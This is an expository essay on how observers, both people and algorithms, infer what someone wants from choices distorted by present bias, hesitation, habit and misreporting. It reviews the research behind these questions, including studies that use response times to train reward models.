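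People's choices also depend on whether they expect their preferences to change. A *naive* person expects their future self to share their present preferences, while a *sophisticated* person knows that those preferences will change and plans around it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* agent, which sticks to the preferences it had at the start, and proves that all three behave optimally, and so equally well, if they discount exponentially. Under other forms of discounting, they may not do equally well.

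O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, when rewards are immediate, people who foresee their own weakness can give in sooner because of it. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 4 units if its owner opens it this week, 7 next week and 12 the week after, and the owner has a present-bias factor of 0.5, which halves the value of any later reward. A naive owner compares 4 now with half of 12 and decides to wait until the third week, but then opens the bottle next week, when 7 beats half of 12. A sophisticated owner foresees this, so they compare 4 now with half of 7 and open the bottle this week.

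This matters to an observer who wants to know how much the owner values mature wine. A naive owner who opens the bottle this week must value the final week's wine at no more than 8, but a sophisticated owner who does the same could value it at 12. To correct for present bias, the observer therefore needs to know whether the owner anticipates it, as well as how strong it is.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people only partly foresee their own lapses in self-control. People sign up for alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs, which would make no sense if they expected to resist temptation without help. Yet people also repeatedly give in to food or cigarettes while predicting that they will resist tomorrow. The smoker who throws away half-full packets seems to expect to be tempted by them, but also to trust themselves not to buy more in the morning, since otherwise throwing them away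 would achieve nothing.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used these ideas to build an observer that infers what people want from behaviour influenced by temptation. Their main example is a street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Donut South is closest to the starting point. Donut North is slightly further away, right beside the direct route to the cafe. A longer route to the cafe passes the noodle shop and avoids Donut North.

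Alice sets off along the direct route to the cafe but turns aside at the last moment and eats at Donut North. This is strange whatever she wants, because if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept going, and if she wanted a doughnut, Donut South was closer. Beth takes the long way round to the cafe and eats there. Evans and colleagues explain Alice as a naive hyperbolic discounter who didn't foresee that she would give in to temptation, and Beth as a sophisticated one with similar preferences who foresaw the temptation and avoided it.

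In an example with invented distances, Donut South is four steps away, Donut North is five, and the cafe is eight by the direct route or ten by the long one. A doughnut is worth 10, the cafe is worth 23, and k is 1 per step.

- At the start, the cafe by the direct route is worth 23/9, or 2.56, compared with 10/5 = 2 for Donut South. Alice heads for the cafe.
- Four steps later, Donut North is one step away and worth 10/2 = 5. The cafe is four steps away and worth 23/5 = 4.6. Alice gives in.
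- Beth knows that the direct route would end at Donut North, which is worth only 10/6, or 1.67, from the start. The long route to the cafe is worth 23/11, or 2.09, which narrowly beats Donut South.

An observer can work backwards through the same sums. If Alice is naive and k is 1, the cafe must be worth more than 18 to her, or she would have gone to Donut South, and less than 25, or she would have walked past Donut North. Her lapse sets both a lower and an upper limit, whereas reaching the cafe by the direct route would have shown only that it was worth at least 25. Beth's detour gives a narrower range, between 22 and 25. If the cafe were worth less to her, she would have settled for Donut South, and if it were worth more, she could have trusted herself on the direct route.

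An observer who allows only for random noise has to treat Alice as very erratic, which makes all her choices weaker evidence. The correcting observer gets a fairly precise estimate from the same path, but the estimate depends on how steeply Alice discounts. If k is 2 instead of 1, the range for the cafe becomes roughly 19 to 30.

### An agent written as a program

Evans and colleagues don't assume that the observer knows k, or even that the person discounts hyperbolically. They write the person as a short computer program made of two functions that call each other. The first chooses an action by the noisy-rational formula. To do so it needs the value of each action, which the second function supplies:

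value(action, d) = payoff / (1 + kd) + expected value(next action, d + 1)

Here d is how far in the future the person imagines taking the action. The value of going north, for example, depends on what the person would do next, so the second function calls the first again to predict that. The two keep calling each other until the imagined walk ends at a restaurant.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ in this program only in the delay they use to predict their next choice. The naive agent uses d + 1, as though it will still see the doughnut from a distance when it is standing outside the shop. The sophisticated agent uses zero, the delay that will apply when it makes that choice. Both use zero when they act, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly. The full program also gives each restaurant one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be delightful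 at first and regrettable afterwards. A further version adds uncertainty about which restaurants are open.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the whole agent instead of to the reward function alone. An "agent" here combines the payoffs the person assigns to the restaurants, their beliefs, whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting, their value of k, and their β. The observer considers a grid of possible combinations, all equally plausible at first, and calculates how likely each one is to produce the observed path. Allowing for another kind of error requires changing the program, but the inference procedure stays the same.

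The textbook applies this method to procrastination. Someone has ten days to finish a task that takes 1 unit of effort, and each day of waiting slightly reduces the reward. They put it off until the last possible day and then do it. One observer assumes the person is noisily rational, and another also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. With two days left, the first observer is almost certain that the person doesn't care enough to do the work, and puts the chance of a last-minute effort at 0.005. The second puts it at about 0.2.

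When the person does the work after all, the first observer has to conclude that they value the reward highly but choose extremely erratically, because they passed up a good option day after day. The second observer also raises its estimate of how much they value the reward, but it barely changes its estimate of how erratically they choose, since it can treat the delay and the last-minute effort as parts of one pattern.

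An observer that allows for a bias can still reach an unflattering conclusion. Alongside the restaurant example, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and never does. Both kinds of observer infer that the person places a low value on helping. The observer that allows for discounting estimates that value somewhat higher, because procrastination explains part of the failure.

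One restaurant example covers three trips by the same person, who eats doughnuts on two of them and reaches the vegetarian cafe on the other by Beth's long route. An observer with no concept of temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. This is only modestly above even because the model still allows for the person being erratic. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less plausible at the outset.

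### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues then gave the same maps to people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations for it on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice's path were that the doughnut had tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred doughnuts, and that the cafe was too far away. People rated temptation highest. For Beth, they rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of wanting variety, enjoying a long walk, and wanting to try the noodle shop.

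But these people had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They used a known preference to identify the error, whereas an observer who corrects for errors has to infer what someone wants from behaviour that includes them. Someone who dismissed Alice's doughnut as an aberration would also still have thought that she preferred the cafe. The result shows that people readily recognise temptation when they know what someone wants.

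In the second experiment, people no longer saw earlier trips, and the walker might be misinformed. In Alice's case the two doughnut shops could now differ in quality, and in Beth's the noodle shop was closed. The researchers asked 31 people to explain Alice's path and 40 to explain Beth's in their own words, and sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. Some people wrote about temptation, including one who thought it was "too much to fight", but more mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known that Donut South was open, or might have liked Donut North better, and Beth might have been heading for noodles and settled for the cafe.

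The model also gave temptation a lower score than false beliefs and preferences in this experiment. This is sensible, because temptation explains these paths only if the payoffs fall within a narrow range, like the 22 to 25 in Beth's case, while the other explanations work for a wide range. However, the reported agreement between people and the model would be easy to get, because it is only that the same three of the four categories came top for both, and the fourth was "other".

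The answers about Alice also show that inferring what someone wants depends heavily on identifying the right mistake. If Alice took her path because she gave in to temptation, she prefers the cafe, but if she took it because she didn't know about the closer doughnut shop, she wanted a doughnut all along.

Only the third experiment asked people to infer a preference from behaviour that might include lapses. Fifty people saw the three trips, in which the person ate doughnuts twice and visited the cafe once, and 54% concluded that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59% and take it as a sign that people use what they infer about someone's planning to work out that person's underlying preferences.

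The evidence for that is thin. The paper reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but for 50 people that is about one standard error. A correct 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%. Both intervals are consistent with people guessing. The comparison with 59% is also odd, because it sets a share of people against the model's degree of confidence. If all 50 people had reasoned exactly like the model and named the likelier preference, they would all have said the cafe.

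The result does count against the simplest alternative, which is that people assume whatever someone chooses most often is what they prefer. In that case nearly everyone would have answered doughnuts, and about half did not. But those who said the cafe may not have been thinking about temptation. They may have noticed the extra distance walked to get there and concluded that the person must really want to go there. The food-truck experiments show that people take effort into account. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a case in which the tempting option also required more effort.

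The walker is only a line on a map, so no one can say whether the people who answered "the cafe" were right. The paper assumes that people are expert judges of each other, which is plausible when the person being judged is looking for lunch, but the experiments don't test it. A test has to compare observers' guesses about real people's present bias with what those people do.

The error model itself is also in some doubt. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. The pattern was strongest among people who chose inconsistently and were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the choices more complicated. It appeared almost unchanged in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and so no temptation to take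 the money sooner.

These results mean that an observer can't assume that a person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow has given in to an impulse. If the person did act on impulse, the observer can correct for it and infer that they would rather have had the $110. If the person struggled with the calculation, the choice is partly a guess, and the observer has more reason to give it less weight. The results concern financial choices, though, and someone standing outside a doughnut shop may well be tempted.

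## How observers use hesitation and personal habits as clues

If a choice may have been partly a guess, an observer can look at how the person made it. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, imagine offering Anne and Bob $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both take the $40, Anne after five seconds and Bob after ten. Anne is probably more patient, because her quick answer suggests that she clearly preferred the $40, while Bob seems to have found the offers nearly equal.

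Bob's answer is also less dependable. In experiments on gambles, delayed payments and sharing money, Konovalov and Krajbich found that people's slower choices were less consistent with their other choices. When asked the same question twice, people were more likely to change an answer they had given slowly.

### Why close decisions take longer

The *drift diffusion model* is psychologists' most common account of how long a choice between two options takes. Suppose someone is deciding between a film and a museum. They keep a running total of evidence, which starts at zero, and each moment's thought moves it a little towards one option or the other. These movements are noisy, but on average they favour the option the person values more, and they favour it more strongly when the difference in value is bigger. The person chooses an option when the total reaches the threshold on that option's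 side. If the options are close in value, the total takes longer to reach a threshold and is more likely to reach the one for the option the person values less.

On a scale that sets the amount of noise to 1, the model gives two formulas:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × threshold × difference))

average time = (threshold / difference) × tanh(threshold × difference)

Here "difference" is the difference in value, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the noisy-rational model with β equal to twice the threshold. So β, which the noisy-rational model leaves unexplained, measures how much evidence the person waits for before choosing.

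With a threshold of 2, someone with no preference takes four seconds on average and picks at random. Someone who values one option 0.5 more than the other takes three seconds and picks the better option 88% of the time. If the difference is 2, they take one second and almost never pick the worse one.

### Working back from a pause

To model how people interpret each other's hesitation, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences*, ran the drift diffusion model backwards with Bayes' rule:

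P(preferences | choice, time) ∝ P(choice, time | preferences) × P(preferences)

In a simple case, the observer knows the threshold is 2 and expects differences in value to follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of the difference is then the threshold divided by (time + 1).

| Time taken | Estimated difference in value | Chance that the person really prefers what they chose |
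|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 92% |
| 3 seconds | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 84% |
| 9 seconds | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 74% |

A slow choice is weaker evidence about which option the person prefers, but it is good evidence that they value the two about equally. Horter and colleagues lower β for a suspect choice, which captures only the first effect. As β approaches zero, the estimate returns to 0 ± 1, and the observer has learned nothing. An observer who accounts for the time also learns that the two values are close, even though this model allows only for random errors.

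Gates and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone who took 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between items in two bowls. They inferred a stronger preference when the choice was faster. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference), each extra second lowered their rating by 2.9 points, a difference of about 17 points between the fastest and slowest choices. About one person in ten gave the maximum rating however long the choice took.

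In the second experiment, 478 people used timing to predict a choice they hadn't seen. Suppose someone quickly chooses A over B, then slowly chooses A over C. The choices alone don't show how B compares with C, but the hesitation suggests that C came closer to A. People did predict that this person would choose C over B, but cautiously, at 8 points from the midpoint of a scale that ran to 50 on either side. When the person had instead quickly chosen B over A and slowly chosen C over A, people predicted B over C more confidently, at 14.5 points. The model predicted equal confidence in these two cases. When the choices alone were enough to determine the answer, people's predictions were 22 to 25 points from the midpoint.

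### Care, difficulty and distraction

A nine-second pause before a choice can mean different things. In the table above, there is a 74% chance that a person who pauses this long prefers what they chose. If they spent six of those seconds checking their phone, they decided in three, and the chance is 84%. If they are very careful, with a threshold of 6, the chance is 97%, because they spent the extra time waiting for more evidence. An observer who mistakes a careful person's slowness for doubt will therefore distrust some of the most reliable choices.

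The question itself can also slow people down. Konovalov and Krajbich list its complexity and the size of the stakes among the factors that affect response times, along with a person's strategy and physical response speed. Even for a single kind of choice, researchers disagree about what slowness means. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes one hypothesis that generous choices take longer because people have to consider someone else's payoff as well as their own, and another that they tend to be fast because generosity is instinctive.

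Gates and colleagues tested whether observers take carefulness into account. They told people that the person choosing was either meticulous or careless, then showed them a fast or a slow choice. Under the model, timing should matter more when the person is careful. If the choice takes nine seconds instead of three, the estimated difference falls by 0.3 for a careful person with a threshold of 2, but by only 0.15 for a careless person with a threshold of 1.

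The three versions used videos, text messages and short written descriptions, with about 480 people in each. In all three, people inferred a stronger preference from a fast choice than from a slow one, and from a careful person than from a careless one. But there was little sign that they treated a careful person's timing as more informative. With videos, the extra effect of timing for careful people was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which was not quite significant. On the 50-point scale used in the other two versions, it was 1.6 points with text messages, which was significant, and 0.8 points with written descriptions, which was not.

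The videos were a poor test because the person looked focused even when described as careless in the text, and many participants said afterwards that this person was being careful. Many made the same mistake with the text messages. The written descriptions conveyed the difference best, and the extra effect was smallest there. People may treat carelessness and slowness as separate signs of a weak preference, without using one to interpret the other. These experiments also can't show whether people's inferences are accurate, because the researchers set the timings and the person in the videos had no real preference to discover.

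### Learning what someone wants from timing alone

*Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) compared observers' inferences with real preferences. The researchers recorded 16 people playing the dictator game, in which a "dictator" repeatedly chooses between two ways of splitting points with a stranger. The researchers used these choices to estimate the share each dictator most liked to keep. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and guessed that share. The observers always saw the two options, and depending on the dictator, they also saw the choices, the response times, both or neither.

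How long a dictator takes to choose can reveal their preference even when the choice is hidden. If a dictator hesitates between keeping 40% and keeping 80%, they probably like the two options about equally, so their ideal share is likely near 60%. The table shows the correlation between observers' final guesses and the dictators' preferences.

| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation with the dictators' preferences |
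|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Response times | 0.41 |
| Choices | 0.84 |
| Choices and response times | 0.84 |

Observers learned from timing alone, but much less than they learned from choices, and timing added nothing once they could see the choices. Seeing the times also did not make them significantly better at predicting four further decisions.

This departs from the Bayesian prediction that people should learn about equally well from choices and from timing. Observers came close to the ideal when they saw choices but fell well short when they saw only timing. With timing alone, the ideal Bayesian model's predictions correlated with observers' final estimates at 0.10, compared with 0.47 for a simpler learning rule, although this difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

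The simpler rule sorts each decision into fast or slow by comparing it with that dictator's average so far. After a slow decision, the observer moves their estimate towards the midpoint of the two options. After a fast one, they assume the dictator took whichever option better fits their current estimate, and become more convinced that the dictator is selfish or generous accordingly. This can reinforce a mistake. Suppose a dictator likes to keep 90%, but the observer thinks the figure is 50%. The dictator quickly chooses to keep 80% instead of 60%. The observer, who can't see the choice, assumes it was 60% and lowers an estimate that was already too low. An ideal Bayesian observer would keep both possibilities open, but would have to track five unknown quantities at once, which Bavard and colleagues suggest may be too much for people. Observers may also have misjudged which decisions were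 slow.

Bavard and colleagues showed observers only each dictator's fastest decisions and the slow ones that best revealed the dictator's preference, so timing was probably more informative than it usually is. They also removed choices that went against the dictator's overall preference. Hesitation might be most useful for spotting such choices, so the finding that timing adds no information beyond the choices themselves may not hold when people make mistakes.

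### Quick habits

Hesitation is a sign of random error, but people often make systematic errors without hesitating. The smoker from earlier, who smokes nine times out of ten but would like to quit, may reach for a cigarette almost immediately. An observer who takes speed as a sign of strong preference will be even more convinced that this person loves smoking.

The drift diffusion model can represent such a habit as a running total that starts close to one of the thresholds. Suppose the smoker slightly prefers to abstain, by 0.25, and has a threshold of 2, but the total starts at 1.8 in favour of smoking. They will smoke on 89% of occasions and take about one second to decide, compared with 3.7 seconds if the total started at zero. An observer who knows the threshold but not the starting point would infer from the choices alone that the smoker prefers smoking by about 0.5. Using the decision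 times as well would raise that mistaken estimate to about 1.6.

Gates and colleagues note that a starting point could represent biases of this kind, such as a tendency to pick whatever is on the right, but they leave open whether people can tell such biases apart from preferences. If people can, a very fast choice should sometimes suggest a weaker preference than a moderately fast one, because the person choosing may barely have considered the alternative. Observers in the first experiment showed no sign of reasoning this way, but the fastest choice they saw took three seconds.

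The smoker's speed is a clue to the habit. Someone with a threshold of 2 who chooses one option 89% of the time should normally take about three seconds, but the smoker takes one. An observer who doesn't know the smoker's usual pace could put this mismatch down to carelessness, so knowing how a person normally behaves helps in recognising a habit.

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, studied how people use knowledge of a person's habits to interpret their movements. Observers generally assume that people move efficiently towards their goals, but many people have mannerisms that serve no goal. If a colleague always swings wide around corners, a wide turn today is no reason to think they wanted to look out of the window. In one experiment, participants quickly learned an individual's peculiar movements and discounted them when inferring that individual's goal. In another,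 participants described in their own words what they had seen. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how efficient it was for that individual, not on how efficient the path was in absolute terms.

The observer corrects for the habit by removing it and interpreting what is left. The evidence is slight, because the work appeared only as a conference abstract, which gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. An odd way of walking is also easier to discount than a habit like smoking, because few people would suppose that the colleague wants to swing wide, whereas some people smoke every day because they want to.

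### Algorithms that time the person

Algorithms can use the same link between time and preference. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the two formulas of the drift diffusion model combine into

average choice / average time = difference / threshold

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation in a system that has limited time to find someone's favourite option by asking them to compare pairs. Response times help most when preferences are strong, because the person then makes almost the same choice every time. With a threshold of 2, someone whose options differ in value by 2 picks the worse one about once in 3,000 choices, and someone whose options differ by 4 does so about once in nine million. Telling these two people apart from their choices alone would take thousands of choices, but the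 first person takes one second on average to choose and the other takes half a second.

In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, the system identified the favourite more reliably when it used the response times. But the simulated people followed the drift diffusion model exactly, so they were never distracted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people recruited online vary in how attentive they are, and suggest tracking their eyes to filter out unreliable response times.

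Later work extends the idea to training reward models. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved that, for simple linear reward functions, the error in a standard estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but far more slowly when the estimate also uses response times. Their method also did better on simulated data and on a partly simulated test with images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. These models can't always adapt from choices alone, but adding response times removes this limitation.

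Timing can also help when many anonymous people disagree. If six people slightly prefer one answer and four strongly prefer another, a count of their choices favours the first answer even if the second has the higher average value. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that response times can reveal the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. They tested the method on real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The estimated direction of the average preference was about 4 degrees from the target with timing and about 6.5 degrees without it, so timing improved an estimate that was already close. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold for deciding. If some people are more careless than others, their quick answers will look like strong preferences.

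*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by comparing each person's response times only with that person's other times, much as an observer might learn a friend's usual pace. On simulated data, the method matched a standard model trained on choices alone while using 61 to 83% as many comparisons.

In real comparisons of language-model answers by 227 people, however, response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because people also had to rate and justify each choice, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. The same method did work when it used agreement among the four people who judged each pair as the sign of a strong preference, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. But if all four share a bias, the method treats their biased answer as a strong preference.

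## How accurate people are about each other's errors

The restaurant experiments showed what observers mentioned and how far they agreed with each other, but not whether they were right, because the walker was imaginary. Other researchers have compared observers' expectations with what real people did.

### Predicting how much others will slack off

Some of the most favourable evidence concerns tedious work. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2025) had people predict both their own present bias and other people's. According to Fedyk's 2016 working paper of the same title, participants spent four weeks doing a task in which they watched characters appear one by one on a screen and pressed a key whenever they saw an asterisk. Each round took a minute. They said how many extra rounds, from 0 to 70, they would do at wages of 10 to 30 cents a round, sometimes for that same day and sometimes for one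 or two weeks later. On the day of the work, the computer randomly picked one of the decisions they had made for that day, and they had to do that many extra rounds or lose a $30 completion payment.

Of the 198 people who finished, 138 predicted their own later choices, 138 predicted the average choices of the others, and 78 did both.

| | Rounds planned in advance | Rounds chosen on the day | Drop |
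|---|---|---|---|
| What people chose | 30.0 | 26.5 | 3.5 |
| What people predicted others would choose | 28.3 | 27.0 | 1.3 |

In their own case, people predicted a drop of only about half a round, too small to distinguish from zero.

To turn a drop like this into a present-bias factor, it helps to look at what each decision weighs up. The pay always arrived after the experiment ended. Someone who decides in advance compares future work with future pay, so present bias shrinks both equally and makes no difference. On the day, the work is immediate and only the pay shrinks. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, people therefore stop adding rounds when

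in advance: wage = cost of one more round

on the day: present-bias factor × wage = cost of one more round

The present-bias factor is the number that best accounts for the gap between the choices people made in advance and those they made on the day. The same calculation, applied to people's predictions, gives the factor they expected. Fedyk (2025) estimates the actual factor at 0.82, which means that a wage of 20 cents motivated people on the day only as much as 16.4 cents would have in advance. People's predictions implied a factor of 0.87 for others, equivalent to 17.4 cents, and 1.03 for themselves, or no present bias.

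By this measure, people foresaw about 70% of other people's bias. The raw figures in the working paper suggest a lower share: people predicted a drop of 1.3 rounds from what others planned to what they did, which is under 40% of the real drop. Most of the shortfall arose because people underestimated how much others would plan to do by 1.7 rounds. Their predictions of what others would do on the day were accurate to within half a round.

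Fedyk also surveyed 57 accounting students on the first day of a course. The students had to choose a company to analyse and email its financial statements to the instructor by 2 April. On average, they expected to do so 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to do so 9 days before it. The actual average was 7 days. The predictions about classmates look accurate, but with so few students, the 95% interval for the error runs from about −5 to 8 days. Fedyk suggests that the students predicted their classmates' behaviour better than the laboratory participants predicted each other's because the students had often seen classmates leave work to the last minute, while the laboratory participants had not seen others choose how many asterisks to look for.

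People did not simply assume that others were like themselves, or they would have put everyone's factor at about 1. But they may still have used themselves as a starting point, and averages can't rule this out. For example, someone who plans 40 rounds might expect others to plan 35, while someone who plans 20 might expect 15.

A low opinion of other people would produce much the same result. Fedyk found that the people who saw the largest difference between themselves and others also tended to overestimate how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have, compared with others. An observer who thinks most people are a bit lazy will predict a group accurately only if it does slack off. A tougher test would ask people to predict the behavior of two groups, only one of which is present-biased, or to say which individuals will abandon their plans.

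Pairing the questions may also have helped. People predicted both others' plans and their choices on the day, and seeing the two questions side by side could suggest that the answers might differ. But those who predicted their own behaviour saw a similar pair and still expected no change, so the pairing can't have been enough on its own.

### Ranking 47 choices between bags of sweets

A much-cited result seems to suggest the opposite, that observers treat everyone as rational. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed the bags of sweets someone could choose from and the bag they chose, which always contained a sweet called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half the students had cards showing electric shocks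 instead of sweets, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. Liu and colleagues (2025) later gave the same task to language models.

Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with the noisy-rational model run backwards, with β set to 1 and the value of a bag equal to the total value of its sweets. In one of their worked examples, each sweet has a 0.6 probability of being worth 1 to the person choosing and a 0.4 probability of being worth 2, so the best estimate of X's value before any choice is 1.40.

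| The choice | Estimated value of X |
|---|---|
| X and A together, or X and B together: takes X and A | 1.40 |
| X and A together, or B alone: takes X and A | 1.45 |
| X or A: takes X | 1.51 |
| X, A or B: takes X | 1.56 |

If every bag contains X, a person's choice of bag gives no evidence about whether they want X. If the chosen bag contains X and another sweet, the person may have wanted the other one, or just more sweets. Choosing X over two alternatives is stronger evidence that the person prefers X than choosing it over one.

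The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, with no parameters fitted to their answers. Jern and colleagues also tried ten simple cues, such as how many sweets the person had passed up. Even after they fitted weights to some of the sweets choices, the cues predicted the rest less well, with an average correlation of 0.77.

The students also agreed with each other, although less about shocks. An individual's ranking correlated with the average ranking at 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks. For 21 of the 39 people who ranked shocks, a single cue described their rankings better than the model did, and the best cue varied from person to person. These results are good evidence about agreement, but they can't measure accuracy because the people choosing were fictional.

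The task also could not have revealed whether observers correct for systematic errors, because nothing on the cards suggested that anyone was tempted, misinformed or acting out of habit. Students only put the cards in order, so someone who trusted every choice half as much could have produced the same ranking. Even a model in which people never make mistakes predicted the rankings almost as well.

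Jern and colleagues needed a separate experiment to find out whether observers expect mistakes. Thirty people judged eight pairs of choices, designed so that an observer who expected perfect choices would see both members of a pair as equally strong evidence of a preference. In one pair, a person chose X over the same alternative either once or several times. If people always choose what they like best, the repeats add no evidence. The observers thought the repeats strengthened the evidence, which makes sense if a single choice might be a fluke. So they expected random mistakes, but the experiment didn't include systematic ones.

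A new version of the experiment could give observers a reason to suspect a mistake, for example by telling them that the chosen bag was next to the till, or that the person had just skipped lunch and the bag was the largest. Observers who correct for such influences should then rank the same choice differently. Until someone runs that experiment, the 0.98 doesn't conflict with Fedyk's results, because it describes how people reason when nothing in particular suggests a mistake.

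### Distrusting what people say about themselves

*Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) came closer to directly testing down-weighting against correcting. It used people's predictable tendency to claim to be more virtuous than they are. One group of students made real decisions about whether to take eight actions, such as donating a dollar to a children's hospital, giving a dollar to a political campaign, or stealing a dollar from another participant. A second group only said what they would do. In the second group, 75% said they would donate to the hospital, but only 62% of the first group did.

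Then 271 people, most of them from those two groups, predicted the real choices. They made an initial guess, saw a random sample of either real choices or claims, and guessed again.

An observer who knows that claims about the hospital run 13 points too high can correct 75% to 62%, whatever their first guess was. An observer who only trusts the claims less ends up somewhere between the claims and their first guess. If they give the claims half the weight, a first guess of 40% leads to 57.5% and a first guess of 80% leads to 77.5%, so distrusting the claims helps only if their first guess was good.

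The predictors behaved mostly like the second observer. They gave claims about 31% less weight than real choices, so they knew that claims were unreliable. But they didn't discount claims more for the actions people lied about most. When more people than expected in a sample admit to something discreditable, the sample deserves extra weight, because few people would invent that. But predictors treated such samples almost exactly like samples of real choices. They did give 18% less weight to claims that were more virtuous than they had expected, so arguably they had some sense of the direction in which people distorted their claims.

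They probably knew enough to do better. A separate group of 39 students rated how socially desirable each action was, and their ratings predicted which claims would be most inflated. Brownback and colleagues note that people did better in a related study by Luca Braghieri, which asked outright how public and private statements would differ. People may know a fair amount about each other's biases but use that knowledge only when a question points to the bias. That would also help explain Fedyk's results.

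The students predicted group averages from distorted reports about behaviour, not from mistaken choices, so people may treat a friend's lapse differently. Still, if observers routinely correct for errors, it is unclear why these students mostly gave the reports less weight instead of correcting for the distortion, even though they knew about it and earned money for accuracy.

Social psychologists have long found something similar when people judge character. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writer had been assigned a side, they tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay favoured Castro more. They drew stronger conclusions when the writer had chosen freely, so they did allow for the assignment, but not fully. Allowing for it only partly can be reasonable. If reluctant writers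 produce half-hearted essays, a persuasive one is some evidence of sincerity, and a reader who doesn't know how much pressure the writer was under has reason to hedge. The students may have been hedging too, though giving a writer no choice of side is about as clear a case of outside pressure as a researcher can set up.

### Tired people predicting fresh people

Observers can also misjudge others because of how they themselves feel at the time. *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2021; later published as *Failures in Forecasting*, 2024) tested this with another dull task, counting symbols in a grid. About 600 "workers" did either 5 or 20 rounds, then said how many more they would do for a bonus. Another 666 people did the same task and guessed the workers' answers, some after 5 rounds, when they were fairly fresh, and some after 20, when they were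 tired. A guess within 5 rounds of the correct answer earned 50 cents.

The table gives rounds per dollar because the two groups of workers had different bonuses. The last row includes only people making their first guess.

| Observer | Worker | Average guess | Workers' real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Tired | Tired | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Fresh | Tired | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Tired | Fresh | 8.4 | 10.6 |

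Observers were almost exactly right about workers in the same state as themselves. Fresh observers overestimated the tired workers' willingness by about 50%, and tired observers underestimated the fresh workers' willingness by about 21%.

Fresh observers had never experienced round 20, so with little knowledge of how others felt, they might reasonably have used their own feelings as a guide. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch think this lack of experience accounts for about half of the fresh observers' error. It doesn't explain the tired observers' error, because they had all been fresh about 20 minutes earlier and could have used their memory of it. The clearest evidence that inexperience isn't the full explanation comes from people who guessed about fresh workers twice. When they were fresh themselves, they guessed correctly. After 15 more rounds, although they knew more about the task, they lowered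 the guess by 19%, and the number of guesses good enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter.

People also overestimated themselves, though by less. Fresh workers overestimated by 30% how much they would do once tired, while fresh observers overestimated others by 50%. This is roughly the reverse of Fedyk's finding that people see other people's weaknesses more clearly than their own, but the two studies asked different questions. Fedyk's participants had to judge whether others would do less than they planned, which people can answer from a general belief about procrastination. A general belief doesn't help much with judging how 20 rounds would feel to someone else, as Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's participants had to do.

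This kind of mistake affects what an observer thinks someone wants. A rested manager who sees a tired employee turn down extra work may think the employee doesn't care about the job. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch mention this possibility but didn't test it in their experiment.

People don't always project. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) ran a simple guessing task in which each participant received a type that was a clue to another participant's type. Between 50% and 70% ignored the clue completely, and there was little sign that people relied on it too much. An abstract label may be easier to ignore than tiredness.

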